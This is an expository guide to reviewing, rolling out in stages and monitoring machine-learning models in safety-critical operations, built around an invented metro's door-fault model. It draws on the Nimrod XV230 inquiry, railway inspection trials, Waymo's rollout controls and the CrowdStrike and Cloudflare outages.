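Reviewers who are short of time start with the project team's summary and may read no further. An approval based on summaries preceded the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, on 2 September 2006. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

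*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how RAF Nimrod XV230 could have been lost despite having an approved safety case. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to that area, which had no fire-suppression system. Design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger, so it had existed for many years when the safety case was due.

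BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement appeared sound because it included a developer, a customer and an outside reviewer.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which destroyed XV230, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team and QinetiQ could still have found out how many there were.

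| Organisation | Its part | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Assess the fatal hazard properly, or disclose how much was unresolved |
| Nimrod project team | Accepted that work and wrote the third phase | Read the reports carefully, involve the aircraft's operators enough, or properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the case |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Read any of the reports before signing, brief its representative adequately, or ask intelligent questions at the key meetings |

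Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team later dealt with the unresolved hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Staff at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Reading a safety argument seems like a formality to reviewers who already believe its conclusion. A hot-air duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 had been a warning. The project team had also assigned a fairly junior person to manage the safety case while the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

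The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The hazard was on the list and its assessment was unfinished, so a reviewer who read the reports in 2004 could have asked why the job was supposedly complete, even without the hindsight to know that refuelling would start the fire. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failures to apply its own procedures and apologised.

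Haddon-Cave cites a similar problem on the railways. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted these documents to be short and front-line staff to have a major role in writing them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Military Aviation Authority, 2014), but not the new name. An operator can get much of the benefit without changing the name. The invented metro could list every open hazard on the first page of its evidence file and assign one reviewer to write the strongest case for refusal.

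### What the approval rate can show

The easiest warning sign to measure is a low refusal rate. Suppose a review board considers 40 models in a year, four of them seriously defective, and refuses one. It has stopped at most one of the four defective models, and none if the model it refused was a good one.

The share of defective submissions that a board refuses can't exceed its total refusals divided by the number of defective submissions. The operator knows how many submissions the board refused, but usually not how many were defective. If all 40 models had been sound, the board would have wrongly refused one by approving only 39.

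A board can also reply that it does most of its work before the meeting. For example, ten of the 40 models might have been seriously defective when the teams first submitted them. If the reviewers' questions led the teams to repair nine, and the board refused the tenth, its approval rate would still be 97.5%, even though it approved no defective model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that change boards at financial firms approved over 90% of major changes, but that figure alone does not prove rubber-stamping.

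This reply depends on the operator's records. If the operator keeps the first version of each file and notes what changed because of a reviewer's question, it can count the nine repairs. If the first and final versions are always identical and the board still approves everything, the operator has more reason to worry. But some teams will fix their models before submitting them because they expect a strict review, and no record will show that. A minimum number of refusals would be a poor remedy, because the board could meet it by refusing good models.

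### Planted defects

A more direct test is to put known defects into an evidence file and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test security screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

The invented metro's record keeper could plant ten defects in a copy of the door-fault file, such as a repair code among the model's inputs or a recall of 88% calculated without the five faults that occurred on days with missing data. If the reviewers find seven of the ten, they have caught 70%. If they also find 14 real defects, and real defects are as hard to find as planted ones, the file probably had 20 real defects (14 ÷ 0.7), six of which the reviewers missed.

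Ten planted defects give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for seven out of ten is about 40% to 89%, so the file could still contain between about two and 21 real defects. Pooling the results of several exercises would narrow the range. The result also depends on who chooses the defects, because a wrong total in a table is much easier to plant and find than a hazard that nobody thought of.

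Reviewers should know that the metro sometimes plants defects in review files, but not which files. The record keeper needs a sealed list of the defects and must give everyone the clean file before the director decides. Otherwise the director could approve a file that still contains them.

### Reading time and conditions

A 200-page file takes six hours and 40 minutes to read at two minutes a page. If the metro's system shows that a reviewer had it open for only 25 minutes, the reviewer can't have read all of it. A long open time doesn't prove that the file was read, because a reviewer can leave it open while doing other work. Checking open times would still have exposed the worst failure in the Nimrod case, where QinetiQ signed without reading any of the reports.

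Conditions can also show whether a review had any effect. The invented metro's director attached eight conditions to the door-fault model's approval, and the limit to 30 trains came directly from the night supervisor's objection. A condition such as "the team will continue to monitor performance" would have been much less useful, because the team already planned to do that. A board could attach ten standard conditions like this to every approval just to appear active. An operator should therefore count only the conditions that changed the applicant's plan, and check later whether staff followed them.

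### Two blind reviews

If two reviewers examine the same file without talking to each other, the metro can estimate how many problems both missed by comparing what each found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If she also found about half of all the defects in the file, her 10 are half of the total, and the file has about 20. As a formula:

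estimated total = (first reviewer's defects × second reviewer's defects) ÷ defects in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With five defects in common, the total would be 24 and about seven would be unseen. With seven in common, the total would be about 17 and only two would be unseen. The result is best used to decide whether to keep looking, not as a count of defects.

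The calculation assumes that:

- both reviewers see the same version of the file, and nobody repairs it between the two reviews;
- the metro can tell when two differently worded comments describe the same defect;
- every reported defect is real;
- one reviewer's finding a defect makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it.

The last assumption is the weakest, because some defects are easier to find than others. Both reviewers will notice an obvious arithmetic mistake and may overlook a subtle data leak, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

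In the extreme case, both reviewers have the same blind spot. Suppose the file has ten more defects, all concerning the doors' rubber edges, and both reviewers are data specialists who know nothing about that part. They still find 12 and 10 defects with six in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the true number is 30. The estimate covers only defects that at least one reviewer could have found.

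Choosing reviewers with different skills reduces the blind spots but makes the formula overestimate the total number of defects. If a data specialist finds 12 defects and a door engineer finds 10, they may have only two in common because they were looking for different things. The formula would then give a total of 60. The metro would do better to use two data specialists to estimate the remaining data defects and have the door engineer review the file separately.

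### AI-written evidence and AI-assisted review

Writing an evidence file used to take a team weeks, which limited how many files teams wrote and how long they were. Even so, Haddon-Cave complained in 2017 that consultants made safety cases long to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor". A team with an AI writing tool can now produce 300 fluent pages in an afternoon without consultants, while the reviewers still have eight hours a week for review.

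A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company announced its target, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance. Human review declined across the company as the total volume of pull requests grew, so volume seems to explain the decline better than leniency towards AI does.

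*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder change in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before AI agents were common. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it. The fall at He and colleagues' company is evidence of what can happen when management pushes hard for output, and other organisations may see a much smaller fall.

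Both sources are studies of computer code, which is easier to check than a safety argument because a reviewer can run it to see whether it works. An AI tool could write "depot staff have confirmed that they have time for the extra inspections" when nobody had asked them, and the sentence would read just as well. The invented metro could require the applicant to attach a source to every factual claim, such as a test log or the name of the supervisor who confirmed it, and have reviewers trace a random sample of claims back to their sources.

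AI can help reviewers too. A tool that listed every hazard marked "Open" would have shown the Nimrod's reviewers what to ask about. But experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers may stop looking once the tool produces its list, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers. An operator can test its tool with planted defects, just as it tests people.

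A shared tool also undermines the two-reviewer estimate. Suppose the file has 20 defects and both reviewers start from the same AI-generated list. They report 12 and 10 defects, as before, but now have nine in common. The formula estimates a total of about 13, which is how many they have found between them, so the metro would conclude that none remained when there were seven more. To avoid this, both reviewers should finish their own lists before either uses the tool.

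The same problem could affect outside approval. The Office of Rail and Road is considering how applicants might use AI to generate evidence that trains and infrastructure meet technical standards, how assessment bodies might use it to evaluate that evidence, and how the regulator might use it in its own assessments. If all three relied on the same AI model, they might all sign off a mistake that the model couldn't detect.

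## Releasing the model in stages

The invented metro's director has approved the door-fault model as advice on 30 older trains for six months, but technicians needn't see any alarms on the first night. The metro can use a staged rollout, in which it first runs the model with nobody acting on the output and then extends the model's use step by step, with set conditions for each extension.

| Stage | What happens to the output | What must hold before the next stage |
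|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Engineers compare it with known faults | The software produces every night's list on time, with results close to the original test |
| Shadow running | The metro stores it and nobody acts on it | Live data arrive in time, and alarms come at about the expected rate |
| Advice | Staff may follow or ignore it | Technicians find real defects and have time for the alarms |
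| Limited fleet | Staff follow it on some trains | No serious new problem, after enough use to have exposed one |
| Full use | Staff follow it on every train | None, but the approval still expires |

The metro combines the advice and limited-fleet stages, because its alarms cover only 30 trains and the night supervisor may choose not to act on some alarms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to models that learn by trial and error, recommends a similar order, with full use only after the team has tested its monitoring and how it would return to the old system.

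### Replay on past data

In a replay, engineers rerun past nights by feeding stored data to the complete software in the order it first arrived. The metro's original test scored the model on one finished record per train per day. A replay also tests the programs around the model. Engineers might find that these programs take 70 minutes to process 300 trains, or that they stop when one train sends no readings.

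A replay can also reveal patterns over several nights. Suppose the model raises an alarm on the same healthy train five nights in a row. The original test correctly counts five false alarms, but the replay shows that the depot would send a technician to the same door five times. The engineers could then suppress repeat alarms for a few days after an inspection, though the reviewers would need to approve that rule too.

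A replay is realistic only if the database stores when each reading arrived.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model makes predictions from live data, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. The researchers measured the model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen infant with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

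The model had scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the useless version did not influence anyone's treatment.

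Shadow running can also expose a data leak. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, notes that engineers sometimes choose test cases using information that becomes available only after the prediction. A live model doesn't have that information, just as the door model wouldn't have repair codes entered the next day.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow running with isolated testing for upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a physical or simulated body. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected problems, and shadow running found the other 40%. One type, instability in how the system retried actions, appeared only under live timing. These percentages exclude any problems that both stages missed.

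A month of shadow running on the invented metro's 300 trains covers 9,000 train-days, with about 104 alarms and 18 disabling faults. This is long enough to check whether the data arrive by 1 a.m., but 18 faults are too few to measure recall precisely. If the model flags 14 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 91%. The faults are still valuable evidence because technicians don't act on alarms during shadow running, so the faults they might have prevented still occur.

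The depot must not see the list during this stage. A supervisor who sees it may sensibly check the top three trains, and the metro would no longer be measuring what happens without the model. The metro also has to decide beforehand how long the stage will last and what it will measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of hospital research, found that methods for shadow evaluation vary and have no common standard.

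### What shadow running misses

Shadow running does not test what happens when someone acts on a prediction. The door model might correctly predict 14 faults, but technicians might find nothing wrong with those doors at 2 a.m. They might also damage a healthy door while inspecting it.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people as likely to become homeless within 12 months. Officials continued to allocate rental assistance in the usual way, and over the following year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. This showed that the model could identify people at risk, but not whether rental assistance would have kept them housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

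The problem is worse when an action changes the model's next input. Suppose a dispatching model in shadow mode recommends holding train A, but the dispatcher sends it ahead. A minute later, the model bases its next recommendation on the situation the dispatcher created. After an hour the metro has 60 recommendations but still doesn't know how the line would have run if the dispatcher had followed them all. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers, describes the same difficulty with systems that recommend products or films, because users can't respond to suggestions they never see. A simulator can help only if it accurately represents how drivers, dispatchers and passengers react.

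Shadow running also can't show what happens when an operator removes a safeguard. American freight railroads ran test programmes to see whether automatic track measurement could replace some visual inspections, but several never reduced those inspections below the legal minimum. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, explained in a letter to the industry's trade association that data from a railroad that doesn't reduce inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

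The hypothetical metro will have the same problem if it applies again to cancel door inspections. Running the model alongside every monthly inspection will show how many developing faults it flags, but not how doors wear over six months without inspection, so even very good results would justify only a small trial at first.

Acting on a model's output may have some welcome effects. According to Railway Supply's *automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*, Norfolk Southern reported that after the company reduced some visual checks, it saw improvements in areas its automatic system couldn't detect, plausibly because inspectors had more time for switches and rail joints. This is the company's own claim. A shadow run could not have revealed such an effect.

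### Advice that staff may ignore

Once technicians can see the alarms, the metro can find out whether they understand them, have time to respond and know what to look for. The model should raise about 63 alarms on the 30 trains in six months, about nine of them correct. If technicians find a defect after only two of the alarms, the model may be performing worse than in its test, or the early signs may be too slight to see. Notes on what the technicians checked would help the metro decide which explanation is right.

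The metro should also record which alarms technicians ignore. *DEPLOYR* suggests tracking whether staff accept each alarm as one way to estimate a model's effect, but comparing accepted alarms with ignored ones can be misleading. Suppose technicians check 50 flagged trains and skip 13, and the skipped trains later have fewer faults per train. The inspections may be useless, or the technicians may have correctly judged which trains were healthy.

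A fairer method is to withhold some alarms at random and compare what happens. The affected trains would still get their ordinary inspections, so they would be no worse off than before the metro had the model. Withholding a warning about brakes would be much harder to justify. The metro would also learn very little from only 63 alarms, so it would have to wait for a larger fleet.

### A limited fleet or district

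Software companies call a small first release a canary. In an example from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a new version handles 10% of the traffic while the old one handles 90%, and the new version's share then grows. Railways can also release models this way, but they usually need months rather than hours to see the results.

BNSF, a large American freight railroad, planned such a trial to replace some visual track inspections with automatic measurement. Its equipment measured track geometry, such as the distance between the rails. It did not use a model that had learned from data, but the decision was very similar to cancelling door inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program* (2018) gives a target for each phase:

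| Phase | Days | Visual inspections of main lines | Maximum track-geometry defects per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–60 | Existing frequency | 6.95 |
| 2 | 61–120 | Once a week | 5.0 |
| 3 | 121–300 | Twice a month | 4.8 |
| 4 | 301–365 | Twice a month | 4.6 |

The target became stricter as inspections became less frequent. If BNSF couldn't meet a target, it had to revise the programme. Five other railroads followed with phased programmes. In 2022 Union Pacific had to petition the regulator to move from its first phase to its second, according to the Department of Transportation's *Notice of petition for approval to move to phase 2*. Each phase can therefore require its own approval.

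These conditions make it hard to promise a launch date. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) reports that the railroads expected to finish in 12 to 18 months, but none met its proposed timetable. BNSF took 28 months and CSX took 32. CSX never tried to go below the required two visual inspections a week.

BNSF's pilot cut the rate of geometry defects by 63% on its main route between Los Angeles and Chicago, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. But the programmes increased automatic measurement while reducing visual inspections, so the improvement could come entirely from the extra measurement. In that case, keeping all the visual inspections might have worked even better.

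In December 2025 the regulator allowed railroads to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to once a week, although the industry had asked for twice a month. It wanted railroads to demonstrate weekly inspections widely before it considered further reductions. Railroads must also measure the track every month and stay within defect limits, or return to inspecting twice a week.

People can meet a numerical target without making anything safer. Track too uneven for fast trains may be legal for slow ones, so a railroad could lower the speed limit just before a measuring run and raise it afterwards without repairing anything. The Federal Railroad Administration expressly forbids this. The invented metro would have a similar problem if it required technicians to find a defect after one alarm in ten, because they could meet the target by reporting trivial scratches.

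### How much exposure a stage needs

"No serious problem in the first month" sounds like a strict condition, but it means little if the problem had few chances to occur. Suppose a problem has probability p of occurring on any train-day, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding it for n train-days is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A trial of 30 trains for 30 days covers 900 train-days. A problem that affects one train-day in 500 has about an 84% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but one that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 9% chance.

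The metro can use the same formula to work out which event rates an event-free trial rules out. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the rate p at which a trial of n train-days would have only a 5% chance of passing without an event. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 900 event-free train-days, the metro can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one event per 300 train-days.

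| Trial | Train-days | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 problem | Rate that an event-free trial supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trains, 30 days | 900 | 9% | Below 1 in 300 |
| 30 trains, 182 days | 5,460 | 42% | Below 1 in 1,820 |
| 300 trains, 100 days | 30,000 | 95% | Below 1 in 10,000 |

With 30 trains, the metro would need 1,000 days to reach 30,000 train-days. If the problem occurred once, the upper limit would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the metro would need about 47,000 train-days to support the same claim. The metro will probably move to full use long before then. That is reasonable if the remaining risk is a delayed train. If a door might open between stations, the metro needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a lock that keeps the doors closed while the train is moving.

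The metro also has to count only the occasions when a problem could occur. If technicians damage one door in every 500 inspections, the chance of seeing such damage in six months depends on the 63 alarms, not the 5,460 train-days, and is only about 12%. If a problem occurs only in frost and five of the first 30 days are frosty, the trial has at most 150 useful train-days. Even those aren't fully independent, since the same cold night affects every train.

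Serious accidents are usually too rare to measure success. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) reports that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any test territory. But the United States had only 382 reportable track-caused derailments in 2020, so a limited stretch of track could easily have none in a year under any inspection policy. The rate of geometry defects is a more useful measure for each phase because these defects are much more common and can lead to derailments.

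### Choosing the first group

The easiest trains are the safest place to begin, but they may reveal very little about the rest of the fleet. Suppose one of the invented metro's lines is outdoors, and rain causes a model-related problem there on one train-day in 500. The problem never occurs underground. In a 30-day trial with 30 trains, the chance of seeing it depends on where they run:

| Trains on the outdoor line | Chance of seeing the problem |
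|---|---|
| None of 30 | 0% |
| 6 of 30 | 30% |
| All 30 | 84% |

Extending an underground trial for another year wouldn't help. A sensible compromise is to start with easy trains, where mistakes do less harm, and require a trial on a difficult group before full use. The director's first 30 trains are an easy group because they are all older trains, on which the model found 91% of faults in its test. Good results on them wouldn't show how well the model works on newer trains, where it found only 60%.

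BNSF's first test territory had about 1,348 miles of track, used mainly by coal trains. Its heavy traffic may well have made it a demanding place to test, but it was unlike many other routes. When BNSF later asked to extend the approach to its entire network, the Federal Railroad Administration approved expansion to only certain new sections.

### Waymo's rollout controls

When Waymo's Safety Board approves new software, it also sets the operating conditions, the pace of the release, a mileage cap and the division of miles among cities. The pace depends on rollout windows, during which each city's cars gradually receive the new version, according to Favarò and colleagues. During these windows, staff follow a preset plan and check whether the software performs as predicted.

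The Board is unsure of p in the exposure formula, so it caps mileage to keep n small. The cap has no effect unless it is lower than the mileage the fleet would otherwise drive.

The division of mileage among cities determines which conditions the cars encounter, because two cities within the approved range of rainfall can still get very different amounts of rain. Suppose rain falls on 5% of the miles driven in one city and 30% in another. If Waymo drove one million miles in the drier city, 50,000 would be wet, compared with 300,000 in the wetter one. The drier city carries less risk if the software handles rain badly, but it also provides less evidence. If no events occurred on the wet miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the event rate at about one per 17,000 wet miles in the drier city and one per 100,000 in the wetter one.

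Favarò and colleagues don't publish the length of the windows or the size of the caps.

### Full use

Some problems appear only when every train uses the model. A trial on 30 trains might need five spare door motors, which the depot already has, while the full fleet might need 50. The best technicians may have volunteered for the trial, and the project team probably monitored it more closely than anyone will monitor routine use.

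A larger fleet also makes it possible to measure whether the alarms prevent faults. If the alarms halved the number of faults, the metro would need to record roughly 45 faults in a comparable group without alarms to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect statistically. Recording that many would take about two years with 30 trains in each group, or five months with 150. If later evidence supports using the model on newer trains, the metro could give the alarms to a randomly chosen half of the fleet before extending them to the rest.

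Once the model is in full use, all 300 trains also depend on the same software and data, so one bad update could affect them all on the same night, even after years without trouble.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare services, as Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports. Although the update contained configuration data rather than a machine-learning model, it shows how a file can pass several checks and still fail everywhere at once.

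CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that looks for signs of an attack on each customer's computer. The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company had no such stages for the small files that specified which new attack patterns the sensor should look for. Those files were meant to help the company respond quickly to new threats.

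CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024. The type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests didn't expose the mistake because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The new type passed a stress test in March, and the first four patterns CrowdStrike released also worked normally.

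One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved it because the checker was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had relied partly on the earlier successful releases, but those releases hadn't tested for this fault, because none of the four patterns used the 21st field. Even four fair trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 53%, at 95% confidence. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials.)

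The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of values, improved its tests and stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing each new pattern to a canary group first, then to successively larger groups. After each step, it collects data on the update's effects before expanding the release or rolling it back. Customers gained more control over when and where they receive these files.

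Staging would probably have contained this failure well, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving the update. A trial on 1,000 computers would have made the problem obvious, but it would be much less useful against a fault that affected one computer in ten million each day. Waiting also leaves computers exposed for longer when an update protects against a new attack, although even a short pause after the first 1,000 computers might have been enough here.

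A similar failure in November 2025 did involve a machine-learning model. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a model to judge whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to respond to new kinds of bots. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the file's size. The larger file went to every machine, where it exceeded a limit in the software and caused the software to fail.

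Nobody had released a new model, so staging only new models would not have prevented the outage. The invented metro has the same weakness if it updates the whole fleet at once with a new table matching door sensors to trains. It could send the table to 30 trains first and wait for a night's predictions before updating the other 270.

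## Monitoring, rollback and approval of later changes

A door-fault model can get much worse without an obvious sign like the computer crashes that followed CrowdStrike's faulty update. It still produces a list at 1 a.m., and technicians still find the occasional bad motor, so months may pass before anyone notices that the list is no longer much help. The invented metro therefore has to decide, before the first alarm reaches the depot, which results would make it stop using the model and who may stop it. It also needs rules for changes, because the director approved one version of the model on 30 named trains, and somebody will soon want a different version or more trains.

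### What to watch

Models often become less accurate after approval because of drift, a change in the data or the world. For example, a new door grease could change the motor readings without making the doors more likely to fail.

| What to watch | In the invented metro | When a problem shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Trains with complete readings by 1 a.m.; typical motor current | The same night | Whether predictions have got worse |
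| Outputs | Number of alarms and of "no prediction" results | Within days | Whether the alarms are right |
| Outcomes | Faults with and without an alarm; what technicians find | After weeks or months | What caused the change |
| Staff overrides | Alarms that technicians skip, with reasons | Within weeks | Whether the staff or the model was right |

Inputs and outputs are quick to check but easy to misread. If the typical motor current rises by 5% across the fleet in a week, somebody has probably changed a sensor or its software, because the motors on 300 trains wouldn't all wear that much in a week. Counting alarms is mainly useful for detecting when the system has stopped working. The model averages about 3.5 alarms a night. If alarms occurred independently, about 3% of nights would have none, and three given nights in a row would all be silent only about once in 33,000 times. Real alarms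 come in clusters, so silent runs are more likely than that, but three silent nights would still be a good reason to check the data feed.

A rise or a fall in how often staff override a model can be a bad sign. If technicians skipped 5% of alarms in January and skip 30% in April, they may be overworked, or they may have learned that the alarms are usually wrong. Dispatchers who used to reject one recommendation in five and now reject almost none may be getting better advice, or they may have stopped checking it. Someone has to ask the staff which explanation is right, because the override rate is consistent with either.

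Monitoring tends to fade when the project team moves on to other work. The Office of Rail and Road expects Great British Railways to monitor whether its safety measures work both during and after a change. The metro could meet that expectation by giving the monthly figures to the safety department, which will remain after the project team leaves.

### A trigger for falling recall

During the trial, technicians act on alarms for 30 trains, and the metro only records the predictions for the other 270. Nearly all the faults therefore still happen, and the metro can count how many the model flagged. The fleet has about 18 disabling faults a month. At 80% recall the model should flag 14 or 15 of them, but in some months it will flag fewer by chance, so the metro needs a trigger low enough that chance alone would rarely set it off.

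If the model flags each fault with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it flags exactly i out of n faults is

C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i faults from n. Adding these chances for every i up to the trigger gives the following results for 18 faults:

| Act when the model flagged | False alert at 80% recall | Catches a fall to 65% | Catches a fall to 50% |
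|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0.4% of months | 14% | 59% |
| 10 or fewer | 1.6% | 27% | 76% |
| 11 or fewer | 5.1% | 45% | 88% |
| 12 or fewer | 13% | 65% | 95% |

The invented metro chooses 10 or fewer and can expect a false alert about once in five years. If recall fell to 50%, the metro would have about a 76% chance of an alert in the first month and a 94% chance within two months. A fall to 65% would probably go unnoticed in any one month, so the metro should also look at the total for the past six months.

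The trigger has to change with the number of faults. In a month with 12 faults, a model with 80% recall would flag 10 or fewer of them about 73% of the time. A trigger of 6 or fewer for that month, or 14 or fewer for a month with 24 faults, would keep false alerts below 2%.

Winter is also a problem, because the model found only 9 of the 15 winter faults in its test. If its true winter recall is 60%, the trigger will go off in about 44% of winter months even though nothing has changed. The metro could set a lower trigger for winter, but it may do better to accept the alerts, since a model that misses two in five faults deserves attention anyway.

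The response to an alert should depend on how the model's alarms are used. As long as they only add inspections, the metro can leave the model running, halt any extension to more trains, and have the data specialist look for the cause. If the alarms had replaced inspections, the metro should restore the inspections before investigating.

### When a repair hides the fault

The trigger works because technicians don't act on most of the alarms. If the metro later extends the alarms to all 300 trains, successful repairs will distort the count.

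Suppose 18 faults are developing in a month and the model flags 14. Technicians repair seven of those 14 in time. The records then contain only the other 11 faults, seven of which had an alarm, so recall appears to be 64% when it is 78%. If technicians repaired all 14 in time, the records would contain only the four faults the model missed, and measured recall would be zero even though the metro had prevented more failures.

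In general, if r is the true recall and e is the share of flagged faults that technicians prevent,

apparent recall = r(1 − e) ÷ (1 − re)

A model with 80% recall appears to have 50% if technicians prevent three-quarters of the faults it flags. Even if they prevent only half, the "10 or fewer" trigger would go off in about 94% of months with 18 developing faults. Worse, the metro couldn't tell a good model with skilled technicians from a poor model with technicians who never find anything.

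One remedy is for technicians to record what they find after every alarm, which the director already requires. A worn motor then counts in the model's favour even though the door never failed. But some worn motors would have lasted another year, and technicians may look harder when they know there has been an alarm. The metro can allow for this by adding some unflagged trains to the inspection list without saying which. Suppose technicians find a defect on 12 of a month's 106 flagged trains and on 2 of 50 unflagged ones. At the unflagged rate of 4%, they would have found about four defects on the flagged trains anyway, so the model led them to about eight. The 50 extra inspections take a little over eight hours. The workshop could also test removed motors to see how close they were to failing.

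The metro could also keep withholding alarms for a small, randomly chosen group of trains. A group of 30 trains would have only about 22 faults a year. If the model flagged 18 of them, the 95% interval for recall would be about 61% to 93%, so this works as a yearly check but not as a monthly trigger.

A better monthly trigger counts the faults that had no alarm, since acting on alarms can't have prevented these. The metro should see about 3.6 of them a month at 80% recall and about nine at 50%. If the monthly number of all faults varies randomly around 18, a trigger set at eight or more unflagged faults gives a false alert in about 3% of months and catches a fall to 50% recall in about 68% of months. That is a little worse than the original trigger, but it doesn't depend on how good the technicians are. A cold spell that doubled the number of faults could also set it off with recall unchanged,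 though the depot would probably want to know about that too.

### Who may withdraw the model

The night supervisor is allowed to suspend the alarms without asking the project team. At 2 a.m. she may be the only person who can see that the list is nonsense, and if she had to reach the director first, she might follow it until morning. The metro should require the director's agreement before anyone restarts the model, because by then there is time to find out what went wrong.

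Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo's field-safety staff can suspend all or part of the company's service, and that a single event has led the company to restrict a service already in operation. If a fault appears only in fog, for example, the company can keep running cars in clear weather.

Some models can't simply be switched off. If a model keeps the pressure in a gas network within limits, stopping it without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on for another ten minutes. The person on duty needs a specific fallback, such as fixed pressure settings that engineers have already tested. Similarly, a driverless car needs somewhere safe to stop.

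The power to withdraw a model is of little use if using it makes people's jobs harder. A supervisor who has to write a long report each time she suspends the alarms will soon start leaving them on. The metro could instead ask her for a one-line log entry and have the safety department complete the report.

### Keeping the fallback usable

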